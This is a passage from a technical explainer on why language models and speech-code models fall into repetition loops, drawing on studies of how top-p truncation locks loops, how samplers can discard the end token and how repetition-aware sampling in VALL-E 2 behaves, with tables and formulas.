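where the sum covers all the other tokens. For t below 1, this sum is largest when one rival holds all of the remaining 1 − q. Even in that case, top-p locks if

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/t} \ge \frac{p}{1-p}$$

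With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a position locks once the loop token's probability q reaches 0.9, because top-p then keeps only that token. At a temperature of t = 0.7, it is certain to lock once q reaches 0.823, where q/(1 − q) equals (p/(1 − p))ᵗ = 9⁰·⁷ ≈ 4.66. It can lock at an even lower q if the remaining probability is spread over many tokens. For example, if the loop token has 0.70 and 30 rivals have 0.01 each, a temperature of 0.7 raises the loop token to about 0.935, which is above the 0.9 threshold.

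Qwen recommends temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for its Qwen3 reasoning models. If a program applies temperature before top-p, these settings leave only the most likely token to sample once its probability before temperature reaches 0.854, or sooner. If the program applies top-p first, this doesn't happen until that probability reaches 0.95. The difference in order may partly explain why the same settings can produce more loops in one program than in another.

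A temperature above 1 has the opposite effect when it is applied before top-p. At temperature 2, top-p 0.9 cannot lock until q is at least 0.988, or higher if many tokens share the remainder. However, making the loop easier to leave this way also lets in the tail of unlikely tokens. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that top-p 0.9 kept in long stories by ten models. The median rose from 2 tokens per step at temperature 1 to about 90,000 at temperature 2. Coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B fixed about a third of a set of real software problems at temperature 1, but none of them at temperature 2 with top-p, because their commands became garbled within a few turns.

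Roush and colleagues found that truncating before applying temperature prevented this collapse for several samplers. With the kept tokens chosen at temperature 1, min-p maintained its quality up to temperature 3. A newer method, top-nσ, is equally stable in either order because it keeps the tokens whose logits lie within n standard deviations of the highest one, and temperature scales the logits and their standard deviation equally. But in these designs a higher temperature cannot undo a lock, because the fixed set of candidates that excludes the tail also excludes the alternatives inside a loop.

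### How often models reach a lock

Chen and Wang tested eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters to find out whether real models become certain enough to lock. They took English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, along with handwritten dialogue lines, list items and code, and repeated each one up to 200 times. They compared samplers on 150 of these units per model. A unit counted as locked only if all its positions stayed locked through the last ten repetitions.

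Top-p 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of the units, depending on the model, and pure sampling locked none. Min-p 0.1 locked at least as many as top-p in every model. The table also shows how likely the sampler was, starting from three copies, to follow a loop to the end of the test.

| Model | Locked, top-p 0.9 | Locked, min-p 0.1 | Locked, temperature 0.7 then top-p 0.9 | Chance of reaching the end from three copies, top-p 0.9 |
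|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 100% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 99% | 100% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% | 97% | 100% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 71% | 85% | 89% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 88% | 91% | 95% | 0.09% |

Gemma-2-9B locked on 95% of the units, but only because the researchers supplied all the copies. The last column shows that if it had sampled from the third copy on, it would nearly always have left the loop before the lock formed, while Qwen3-8B would usually have stayed. These figures may understate the risk in ordinary use, because the units were not loops the models had produced themselves. Mahaut and Franzon found in Pythia that loops that arise naturally tend to have high probabilities from the first cycle.

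Locks take time to form because every position has to reach the threshold. In all eleven models, the typical token's probability was above 0.9 after a single repetition, but it took 5 to 71 repetitions, depending on the model, before half of the sentences had every token above 0.9. Applying a temperature of 0.7 before top-p made the final lock happen earlier in every model.

Top-p can lock a loop even when the model is not nearly certain to repeat the whole unit. After 200 repetitions, Llama-3.2-3B still had a median chance of about one in ten of leaving the loop during the next copy under pure sampling. Top-p 0.9 still locked 95% of its units, because no single position had enough probability outside the loop for another token to survive truncation. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding chance was about one in 6,300, so a loop of 20-token units would last well over 100,000 tokens on average even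 without truncation.

The lock conditions are exact. Chen and Wang compared them, in four of the models, with a full calculation of which tokens the sampler would keep, and the two agreed at all of the roughly 160,000 positions in each model. Some locks open again as the probabilities shift. Of 1,650 units across the eleven models, 1,612 locked at some point under top-p and 1,568 were still locked at the end.

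The typical log-odds after 200 repetitions ranged from 6 to 18, which would also limit eta sampling. With its usual threshold of 0.0009, eta sampling would lock a position once the log-odds passed about 7, because the combined probability of all the alternatives would then be below the threshold.

### Loops that last without a lock

Removing truncation prevents locks, but it does not prevent long loops. Chen and Wang had two models produce structured text such as JSON, tables and logs, with a limit of 3,000 tokens. They counted the outputs in which a loop continued to the limit, out of 360 for each setting:

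| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.6 with recommended truncation | 59 | 54 |
| Temperature 0.6, no truncation | 53 | 40 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 24 | 0 |

At temperature 0.6, removing the truncation stopped only 6 of Qwen's 59 outputs and 14 of Llama's 54 from looping. Raising the temperature to 1 made a larger difference, so in these tests the low temperature accounted for more of the looping than the locks did.

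The survival product shows how a low temperature can make a loop look locked. Suppose each token in the earlier ten-token unit has a probability of 0.99 and a single rival. A temperature of 0.6 raises that probability to 0.9995. The loop then lasts for about 211 more copies on average, compared with 9.5 at temperature 1, and has a 24% chance of filling another 3,000 tokens. If it does, a user with a 3,000-token limit could not tell it from a locked loop.

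A rule that always kept two tokens would prevent locks but wouldn't necessarily end loops, because the second token might be very unlikely. If its probability were one in a million, the sampler would draw it about once in a million steps.

Llama improved at temperature 1 without truncation, but its outputs also contained fewer of the list items that the prompts requested, 47% compared with 66% under the recommended settings. Qwen's share rose from 34% to 40%, so whether the change was worthwhile depended on the model.

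Steps with only one choice are also common in text that does not loop. In the stories that Roush and colleagues examined, min-p 0.1 at temperature 1 kept a median of one token per step, so at least half of the steps involved no choice. On a separate set of long writing tasks where models could stop naturally, over 90% of the texts had neither lasting loops nor serious incoherence. The danger arises when every step around a loop is forced, because an occasional free choice is enough for ordinary text to move on.

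The theory also covers only exact repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues distinguish tight loops, which repeat a short phrase word for word, from soft loops, which repeat content in a numbered list. Because the number changes with each item, a soft loop never repeats exactly the same sequence of tokens. The survival product could still give the probability of any particular continuation, but measuring identical copies does not show how likely the list is to continue.

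### When the sampler excludes the end token

A locked loop can never stop, because the sampler has discarded the end token. Truncation can also discard the end token when the text is not repeating. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that discarding the end token can make a text infinitely long.

A model is consistent if it has zero probability of producing an infinite text, so pure sampling from it always stops. Greedy decoding, beam search, top-k and top-p can still run forever on such a model. The proof uses a small recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries its memory forward in a list of numbers. The network's weights always give ordinary tokens positive logits and the end token a negative one.

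The end token then ranks last at every step. Its probability still stays above a fixed positive value, because the numbers in the network's memory stay between −1 and 1, so pure sampling eventually draws it. A sampler that discards even just the least probable token can never draw it. If the end token had a probability of 1% at every step, pure sampling would have about a one in 3.5 million chance of continuing past 1,500 tokens. Top-p 0.9 would be certain to continue past that length if more probable tokens always made up the first 90% of the probability.

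The theorem shows only that such a model exists. To see whether trained models behave this way, Welleck and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, on sentences from Wikipedia. They gave each network the first ten tokens of a sentence and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training example.

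| Decoding method | Simple network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Greedy decoding | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Top-p 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| Top-p 0.2, end token always kept | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Top-p 0.4 | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| Top-p 0.4, end token always kept | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Failures were rare with top-p, even at these very low settings. They were more common with a whole-word vocabulary, where top-p 0.2 failed to stop in 2.49% of cases with the simple network and 0.76% with the LSTM. The smallest GPT-2 did much worse under greedy decoding, reaching a 500-token limit in 38% of its continuations after further training on Wikipedia text.

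The simpler of the two remedies, included in the table, adds the end token to the kept set at every step. Rescaling can only raise the end token's probability, so it is at least as likely as under pure sampling, and the text must eventually stop. Welleck and colleagues attribute the few remaining failures to the 1,500-token limit, since text that is guaranteed to stop eventually can still run past it.

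Even with the end token added to the candidates, a locked loop could take a very long time to end. If the loop token has a probability of 0.99 and the end token 0.0001, the sampler has about a one in 9,900 chance of stopping at each step, so the text would repeat for thousands of tokens first. Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler can still enter a repetitive cycle, although the cycle must end.

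### Building the ending into the model

The remedy that keeps the end token available does nothing for greedy decoding, which takes only the most probable token. Welleck and colleagues therefore also designed a self-terminating model, in which the end token's probability rises at every step:

$$P_t(\text{end}) = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{t} \sigma_i$$

The network computes each $\sigma_i$, which is at most 1 − ε. The product therefore keeps shrinking, and the end token eventually becomes more probable than all other tokens combined. With ε = 0.001, this takes at most about 700 steps. With ε = 0.0001, it can take almost 7,000, which is why a few outputs at that setting still passed the 1,500-token limit.

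In GPT-2, the self-terminating design reduced the share of greedy outputs that reached 500 tokens from 38% to zero. It also made the model worse at predicting real text, raising its perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3.

Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, suspected that the constant rise was responsible for this cost. A text might end after "I am a boy", or it might continue with "and you are a girl". Once it continues, the chance of ending should drop sharply, but the self-terminating model cannot lower it. Their alternative raises only a minimum:

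$$P_t(\text{end}) = 1 - (1-\sigma_t)(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

Here $\sigma_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The end token's probability can rise or fall from step to step, but it never drops below 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Because this minimum approaches 1 as t grows, greedy decoding, top-k, top-p and beam search must all stop eventually.

With ε = 0.00001, this version of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.69, essentially the same as the ordinary model's 20.72. But at this ε, the guarantee has little effect on texts of normal length. The minimum is only 1% after 1,000 tokens and does not reach one half until about 69,000, far beyond the 1,024 that GPT-2 can process.

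With top-p 0.2, 25% of ordinary GPT-2's outputs reached 1,000 tokens, compared with 21% for the new version, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The older self-terminating model's share was 73%. Raising ε to 0.0005 reduced the share under greedy decoding from 27% to 7%, but perplexity rose to 21.63.

Top-k sampling with k = 2 had no such failures in unmodified GPT-2. The second most likely token was apparently probable enough for the text to leave the loop and end. The newer models that Chen and Wang tested can assign a much higher probability to continuing a loop, so the same result may not hold for them.

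### Failing to stop is not the same as looping

A model that is guaranteed to stop can still repeat itself. Choi and colleagues give an example in which the older self-terminating GPT-2 described a building made of concrete, steel and wood. It kept returning to what the exterior was made of, even though its end token became more probable with every word. The guarantee only limits how long such a passage can last.

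A model can also run out of tokens before it answers, even when it isn't looping. In another experiment, Chen and Wang gave Qwen3-4B structured tasks with known answers and a limit of 3,000 tokens. With the recommended settings, 24% of the outputs contained no answer when generation stopped, mostly because the model was still reasoning. Only one of the 360 outputs contained a loop.

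## Why are models that generate speech codes especially prone to loops and drift?

Models that generate speech codes make many more choices per word than text models, and they often choose among codes that sound almost the same. They also have to track their position in the text, even though no single code identifies a word. These features could explain why VALL-E had trouble with both cautious and random decoding, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

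### VALL-E's unreliable single attempts

VALL-E used pure sampling for the first code of each step because greedy decoding kept producing silence. Its output varied between attempts as a result. When Wang and colleagues generated one sentence twice, the two versions had different lengths and speaking rates. Some attempts also contained mistakes.

Word error rate measures these mistakes as the share of words that are wrong when a speech recognizer transcribes the audio. Recorded human speech scored 2.2% and VALL-E scored 5.9%. In a separate test, VALL-E's second model was given the first codes from real recordings and filled in the other seven. The error rate was only 2.8%, so most of VALL-E's extra errors came from the autoregressive model that generates the first codes.

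Chen and colleagues later retrained VALL-E and found that taking the best of five attempts at each sentence, instead of a single attempt, lowered the error rate from 3.1% to 0.8%, below the 1.6% for recorded speech. They used the error rate both to choose the best attempt and to score it, which makes the 0.8% look better than it should. Still, another attempt usually avoided the mistake, which suggests that unlucky draws caused most of the errors.

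### Many steps per word

A long sequence gives the sampler more chances to draw a bad code, and it may also make the model's predictions worse. VALL-E's error rate on VCTK, a collection of recordings by speakers with varied accents, rose from 2.4% with a three-second voice sample to 5.8% with a ten-second one. The longer sample adds about 525 steps to the context. Chen and colleagues suggest that long contexts cause the model to lose the alignment between text and sound, but they did not measure the alignment.

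They tested sequence length more directly by training versions of VALL-E 2 that predict several consecutive codes in one step. The table shows word error rates for one attempt per sentence.

| Codes per step | LibriSpeech | VCTK, 3-second sample | VCTK, 5-second sample | VCTK, 10-second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
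| 8 | 4.2% | 5.0% | 4.8% | 8.0% |

Pairing the codes helped with the longer voice samples, hurt with the shortest and made no difference on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The VCTK test used one sentence from each of 108 speakers, so a few words could account for the smaller differences. Grouping also has a drawback, since the model predicts each code in a group without seeing the others. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that shorter sequences are more reliable.

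### Codes that sound alike

The same sound can produce different codec codes, whereas the same text always produces the same text tokens. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, encoded short segments of speech twice, once within the full recording and once cut out of it. With EnCodec, the codes from the first three codebooks matched only 61.5% of the time. The codes differ because the encoder also uses the surrounding audio, although listeners can hardly tell the reconstructed sounds apart.

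Liu and colleagues then trained a codec to be more consistent in two ways. One made the encoding of a segment resemble its encoding within the full recording. The other made the encoding change less when they shifted the phase of the sound waves slightly, which people cannot easily hear. They trained a copy of VALL-E on each version of the codec:

| Codec training | Matching codes, first three codebooks | VALL-E's word error rate |
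|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.5% | 4.73% |
| Phase shifts only | 16.2% | 2.24% |
| Cut segments only | 90.9% | 2.36% |
| Both | 90.7% | 1.84% |

Both methods made VALL-E more accurate, so the choice of codec matters. But training with phase shifts halved the error rate while barely changing how often the codes matched. Consistency between cut and uncut segments therefore can't be the whole explanation.

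Many codes are also interchangeable after a model has generated them. In *Principled Coarse-Grained Acceptance for Speculative Decoding in Speech*, Yanuka, Dixon and colleagues (2025) studied Llasa-8B, a speech model with a vocabulary of 65,536 codes. They grouped codes that the model represents similarly, then replaced every code that had a similar neighbor with a random member of its group. This changed 91.4% of the codes but raised the word error rate by less than one percentage point and made the voice only slightly less similar to the target. They made the replacements after generation, so the test doesn't show how well the model would have continued from the new codes.

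Interchangeable codes could explain why greedy decoding produces silence. Suppose a model divides a probability of 0.80 equally among 20 codes that would all continue a word correctly, so each gets 0.04. If a single silence code has 0.12, greedy decoding chooses silence even though speech is far more likely overall. Top-p 0.1 does the same because the silence code reaches the threshold alone. Top-p 0.5 keeps ten of the speech codes and raises the probability of silence to 0.12/0.52, or 0.23. Pure sampling leaves it at 0.12, but it can also pick from the codes that share the remaining 0.08, some of which may not fit at all.

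The same arithmetic favored an easy step over several hard ones in Pipis and colleagues' account of reasoning models. For VALL-E, this explanation remains a conjecture because it depends on how the model divides its probability when silence begins.

Image generators can have interchangeable codes too. *CASCADE* (2026), which describes a method for generating images faster, treats codes as interchangeable when they lead to similar internal features in the model. In one example, different codes all represent part of a dog. But only some codes are interchangeable in a given context, and their existence does not show that image models loop or drift as speech models do.

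### Normal repetition and keeping place

A speech model can't avoid repeating codes altogether, because pauses and sustained sounds may require repetition. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) indirectly measures how often codes recur in normal speech, using a check that flags a newly drawn code if it already appears too often in the previous ten steps. On sentences without consecutive repeated words, the check flagged 10.8% of the steps taken by Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, a small speech model, even though the model spoke the tested words correctly. An ambiguity in the check's published formula could change the number of flagged steps by about half. The figure also comes from only one model, and a codec that produces more codes per second may repeat them more often.

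The model must also keep track of which words it has already spoken. VALL-E has to infer this from hundreds of codes, while a text model copying a sentence can match its output to the original word by word. Wang and colleagues attributed VALL-E's skipped and repeated words to misalignment but did not measure the misalignment. Later systems explicitly align text and sound.

### When the text itself repeats

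A model should be most likely to lose its place in a text when the words are identical. Borodin and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The dog was very big and it ran across the field", repeating "very" up to 32 times. Each had a control sentence with the same number of words, but with different words such as "quite", "really" and "truly" in place of the copies. If length caused the errors, models should do equally badly on both.

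They tested six models from three families, generating each sentence three times with the models' usual settings. The models performed similarly on both kinds of sentence up to four repetitions. With six or more, they produced the right number of words in 94.3% of the controls but only 18.2% of the repetitive sentences. Accuracy on the repetitive sentences fell from 40.5% at six repetitions to 6.8% at 32. The last three systems in the table were not part of the original six.

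| Model | Repeated words exactly right | Controls exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B | 13.3% | 91.5% |
| Llasa-3B | 16.9% | 94.1% |
| Llasa-8B | 11.8% | 93.2% |
| XTTS-v2 | 16.7% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-TTS-0.6B | 7.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-TTS-1.7B | 38.9% | 98.9% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 28.9% | 93.3% |
| F5-TTS | 25.6% | 85.6% |
| VITS | 65.6% | 58.9% |

The results exclude about a quarter of the outputs, mainly because the recognizer could not transcribe one set of words or because the audio reached the length limit. Including them reduces the gap from 76 to 62 percentage points. The controls also reused their eight replacement words in longer sentences. When Borodin and colleagues generated new controls that never reused a word, the models got 83.1% of them right, compared with 10.0% of the repeated sentences.

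Length does matter in much longer texts. Four of the models spoke a median of 46 words when given a 48-word control text, but only 66.5 when given a 128-word one. With repeated sentences, the median fell from 25 words to 17 as the text grew from 48 words to 128.

Another possible explanation is that repeated sentences are unusual. Borodin and colleagues checked this with two text models, and under both, the repeated sentence was usually more predictable than its control. But repetition is predictable to text models partly because each copy raises the probability of the next, so this result is weak evidence of how often speech training data contains twelve copies of "very". The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of repetition from that of its frequency in the training data.

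### Repetition without neighboring copies

The errors do not depend entirely on having the same word twice in a row. In another test, Borodin and colleagues kept the number of words fixed and varied the period, the number of words before the pattern starts again. A period of two gives a pattern such as "quite really quite really". These are the combined results for four models:

| Period | Exactly right |
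|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 47.9% |
| 4 | 73.6% |
| 8 | 93.1% |

At period two, where no word stands next to a copy of itself, more than half of the gap between periods one and eight remained. Periods three and six gave results between those of their neighbors. Adding commas, full stops or "and" between identical words hardly helped, so the models were not just failing to separate the copies.

It is less clear whether the regular order or the small number of different words causes the difficulty. When the researchers shuffled a four-word pattern without putting identical words next to each other, accuracy rose by 17.8 points in both Qwen models but fell by 30 points in XTTS-v2. Accuracy also fell slightly in Llasa-1B, but that could be chance.

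Borodin and colleagues tested a new design, CosyVoice 2. Before generating any audio with it, they predicted a gap of 65.3 points, and the measured gap was 64.4. The close agreement was partly luck, since the prediction's 95% interval ran from 5.9 to 93.3 points. Still, the result shows that the problem extends to a model whose design they had thought most likely to avoid it.

### Why the choice of recognizer matters

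Counting the repetitions requires a speech recognizer that transcribes every one. Borodin and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3, a widely used recognizer, on audio they made by joining copies of a recording. Whisper returned no text in 60 of 108 trials. In the other 48, it found a median of a quarter of the copies. Whisper generates its transcript autoregressively, so it can have the same trouble with repetition as the speech models.

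They instead used a recognizer based on connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which predicts characters for each short slice of audio without using its earlier output. It recovered the correct count in the median trial. It can merge identical neighboring words, which could make the repeated sentences look worse than they are. But merging cannot explain the errors at period two, and the gap remained between 65 and 77 points with four recognizers.

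### Miscounting is different from a truncation loop

When Borodin and colleagues tested eight or more repetitions, 51.3% of outputs stopped early or contained too few copies, while 36.3% looped or contained too many. Truncation may have locked the model into a loop in some of the second group, but in the first group, which was the majority, the model moved on too soon and so was clearly not trapped.

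Changing the sampler did little to help. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-TTS-0.6B was right on 11.1% of repeated sentences and 83.3% of controls, compared with 8.3% and 83.3% with its usual sampling. The gap between repeated sentences and controls also remained with repetition-aware sampling. None of the greedy outputs reached the length limit, so not every speech-code model produces endless silence under greedy decoding. This model normally uses a mild repetition penalty, which might help prevent it.

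A simple calculation shows why a sampler cannot solve the counting problem alone. Suppose a model has no record of the count and moves on after each copy with a fixed probability c. The chance of producing exactly k copies is

$$(1-c)^{k-1}c$$

The chance of being right is highest when c = 1/k, but even then it is only 6.7% for six copies and 1.2% for 32. The tested models scored 40.5% and 6.8%, so they seem to have some information about the count, but not enough to get it right reliably.

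### Two systems that do not work code by code

The miscounting also occurs in a model that is not autoregressive and does not generate speech codes. F5-TTS generates a whole utterance in parallel, but its accuracy was 60 points lower on repeated sentences than on controls, a gap close to those of the autoregressive models. VITS, which also generates in parallel, was slightly more accurate on repeated sentences than on controls.

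Borodin and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two systems handle time. VITS predicts a duration for each unit of the input text, so every requested copy has its own place in the output. F5-TTS estimates only the total duration and has to arrange the words within it. When they gave F5-TTS a suitable total duration, its accuracy rose from 43.3% to 76.7% for six and eight repetitions but stayed at 16.7% for 12 or more. A wrong duration estimate therefore explains many of the failures at six and eight repetitions, but not those at 12 or more. The broader explanation about how the systems handle time is based on only two systems, and the researchers proposed it after seeing their results.

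### Do the model's internal states become identical?

One theory, which grew out of work on Whisper, held that repetition makes a model's internal states converge until the model can no longer distinguish the copies. In *From Dispersion to Attraction*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) argued that large speech recognizers can stop following the audio when their layers compress different signals toward one dominant direction. They found that the self-attention activity of a large Whisper model used 2.34% fewer effective dimensions on distorted speech than on clean speech. This was weak evidence for compression, because the drop disappeared when they counted only the ten strongest directions. They also compared layers within the network, not successive repetitions.

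Applied to repeated words, the theory treats the model's state after one copy as a function F of its state after the previous copy. F is a contraction if it brings any two states a and b closer together:

$$\lVert F(a)-F(b)\rVert \le q\lVert a-b\rVert, \qquad q<1$$

With q = 0.5, ten more copies would shrink the difference between two states by a factor of about 1,000. The states after 20 and 21 copies would then be almost identical, so the model could not reliably stop at the right point.

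Borodin and colleagues estimated q in five models by calculating how much the step from one copy to the next could magnify a small difference in the state. The typical value ranged from 21 to 348, depending on the model, and none of the 346 sentences they measured had a value below 1. Controls gave similar results. These results rule out the kind of contraction the theory requires.

The value of q does not prove that the states retain the count, because q describes only the direction in which differences grow most. Differences in other directions could still shrink, and an earlier estimate based on the typical spread of the states gave values below 1. The researchers therefore also tried to predict the requested number of copies from the states late in each utterance. Up to 32 copies, these predictions explained about half of the variation. Beyond 48, they did no better than a constant guess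 in two of the Llasa models.

The models counted better when they spread their attention more evenly over the copies, whereas the theory predicted that they would count worse. Repeated text did produce new internal states more slowly, at a median of 46% of the control rate, but in most models the number of distinct states kept growing. Borodin and colleagues tried to change the count stored in the states to see whether the speech would change with it, but their method failed a basic check, and they could not determine whether the models lose part of the count or fail to use what they still have.

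## How does repetition-aware sampling work, and how well?

Repetition-aware sampling draws each code by top-p and then checks whether it has appeared too often in the last ten steps. If it has, the sampler draws again from the model's full distribution. Chen and colleagues introduced the method with VALL-E 2 in 2024 so that the model could use a small top-p without looping. The method requires no retraining, and the extra draw takes almost no time compared with running the network.

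### The algorithm

VALL-E 2 uses the method only for the first of the eight codes at each time step. Each first code takes five steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every code from the text, the codes of the voice sample and the codes generated so far.
2. The sampler draws a code by top-p.
3. It calculates the repetition ratio r, the share of the codes in a recent window that match the drawn code.
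4. If r is greater than a threshold, it discards the code and draws a replacement from the full distribution.
5. It adds the result to the sequence and moves on.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold to 0.1 and the window to ten steps, or 0.13 seconds of sound at 75 steps a second. At the start of an utterance, the window includes the end of the voice sample. They tried top-p values from 0, which means greedy decoding, to 0.8 in increments of 0.1. The sampler does not check the replacement, so it can pick the same code again.

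### The resulting probabilities

The algorithm never changes the model's probabilities directly, but its two draws together amount to a new distribution. Let P(x) be the model's probability for code x, and N(x) its probability under top-p after rescaling. Let R be the set of codes that would fail the check at this step. The chance that the first draw fails is

$$\rho = \sum_{y \in R} N(y)$$

and the probability that the sampler finally produces x is

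$$S(x) = \begin{cases} N(x) + \rho\,P(x) & \text{if } x \notin R \\ \rho\,P(x) & \text{if } x \in R \end{cases}$$

A code that has not repeated too often can come from either draw. An over-repeated code can come only from the second.

Suppose that A has appeared too often in the four-token example, where the probabilities are 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. Top-p 0.9 draws A with a probability of 0.60, and the sampler then redraws using the original probabilities. The redraw produces A with a probability of 0.55, so A's final probability is 0.60 × 0.55, or 0.33.

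| Sampler | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.9 with the redraw, A over-repeated | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.5 with the redraw, A over-repeated | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

At top-p 0.5, A is the only code kept, so the first draw always fails and the method becomes pure sampling. At top-p 0.9, it makes A less likely than pure sampling would. If x is the only over-repeated code that top-p keeps, and the kept codes have a total probability p′, then

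$$S(x) = \frac{P(x)^2}{p'}$$

This is smaller than P(x) as long as top-p keeps at least one other code, so the method discourages a repeated code most in that case. In a lock, x is the only code top-p keeps, so p′ equals P(x) and the formula gives P(x). The method then only restores the model's own probabilities.

### How long can a silence last?

Restoring those probabilities ends many silences. Suppose the voice has stopped and the model gives one silence code a probability of 0.95 at every step. Top-p sampling with p = 0.8 would keep only that code and repeat it forever. The redraw lowers the chance of another silence code from 1 to 0.95, so the silence ends after 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 more steps on average.

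| Probability of the silence code | Average steps until another code | Time | Chance of more than one further second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.27 seconds | 2% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.3 seconds | 47% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 13 seconds | 93% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 2.2 minutes | 99% |

The redraw also makes the end token available again, so the utterance can finish, which it could not do under top-p alone. If the model gives the end token 0.04 of the remaining 0.05 probability, four out of five redraws that leave the silence will, on average, end the utterance.

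The method treats a legitimate pause the same way. After the first one or two silence codes, pure sampling determines how long the pause lasts, so its length depends on the model's own probabilities. This suits speech, where forbidding repeated codes outright would cut off pauses and held vowels.

Repetition-aware sampling does not raise the chance of leaving a loop as the loop gets longer. It redraws the same way whether a code fills the whole window or barely fails the repetition check, so a ten-second silence is no easier to leave than a half-second one. If the model assigns the silence a higher probability as it continues, as text models do with repeated phrases, the chance of leaving shrinks and the method does not compensate. Chen and Wang point out that in pure sampling, a very small chance of escape can have the same effect as none when the number of tokens is limited.

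Silences made of several interchangeable codes can also last longer than the table suggests. Suppose 20 silence codes share a probability of 0.95 equally and top-p keeps only codes from this group. Many of the codes drawn will pass the check because they have not appeared recently, and the silence will continue without a redraw. If one earlier occurrence in the window is enough for a code to fail, roughly 40% of draws fail and the silence lasts a little over half a second on average. If it takes two earlier occurrences, only about 9% fail and the average is about three seconds.

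### One earlier occurrence or two?

The published formula leaves it unclear how many occurrences the check requires. Chen and colleagues define the ratio as

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\mathbb{1}(c_t = c_{t-k})$$

where $c_t$ is the newly drawn code and K is 10. The sum runs from 0 to 10, so it has eleven terms, although the formula divides by ten. At k = 0, it compares the new code with itself, which always counts as a match. Taken literally, a code that has not appeared recently already has a ratio of 0.1. That is not greater than the threshold, so the code passes, but a single earlier occurrence raises the ratio to 0.2 and triggers a redraw.

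The literal formula can give a ratio of 1.1, which is odd for a share and suggests a slip. If the sum should start at k = 1, one earlier occurrence gives exactly 0.1 and passes, and it takes two to trigger a redraw. The difference determines which loops the method can detect. The table assumes that every code in the loop is different:

| Steps in one cycle of the loop | Earlier copies of the new code in the window | Redraw if one is enough | Redraw if two are needed |
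|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 to 10 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 11 or more | 0 | No | No |

A loop with a cycle of more than ten steps never triggers the check under either reading, because the previous copy of each code has already left the window. The sampler then behaves exactly like ordinary top-p, and if every step is locked, the loop cannot end. A spoken word takes about 30 steps at EnCodec's rate, so a loop that repeats a whole word has a cycle much longer than the window.

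Real words usually repeat some codes within 30 steps. A held vowel, for example, may use the same code several times within a few steps, which can trigger a redraw. One redraw per cycle can be enough to break a loop, but it may take a while. If only one step in a 30-step loop triggers a redraw, and the redraw has a 0.95 probability of picking the loop's code again, the loop runs for another 20 cycles on average, or about eight seconds.

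The window would cover more speech with a slower codec. At 12.5 steps a second, a ten-step window lasts 0.8 seconds, long enough to include a word or two. It would detect some words repeated by mistake, but also flag words that the text repeats.

### Side effects in normal speech

*MSpoofTTS* (2026), which proposes a different sampler for speech codes, objects that counting repetitions is a crude test. It argues that the method may suppress probable codes too much and make the output unstable or too random.

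The formula for S(x) partly supports the first objection. Suppose a held vowel has one code at 0.60 and another at 0.35, and top-p 0.9 keeps both. Once the first code fails the check, its probability drops to 0.38 and the second code's rises to 0.59, so the sampler is now more likely to pick the code that the model ranks second. This may do little harm if the two codes sound alike, as many codec codes do, but it matters more if the second code starts a different sound.

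The redraw also readmits the tail of improbable codes that top-p removed. How much this matters depends on how often the check fails in normal speech. If VALL-E 2 had the 10.8% rate that Borodin and colleagues measured in Qwen3-TTS-0.6B, ten seconds of speech would involve about 81 redraws instead of 750 draws from the full distribution. With bad codes at 1% of the probability, the chance of avoiding all of them would be

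$$0.99^{81} \approx 0.44$$

compared with 0.0005 under pure sampling. Even with a top-p that removes every bad code from the first draw, more than half of such utterances would therefore contain at least one. The method reduces the risk of drift substantially but does not bring it down to the level of a small top-p alone.

### Error rates in VALL-E 2

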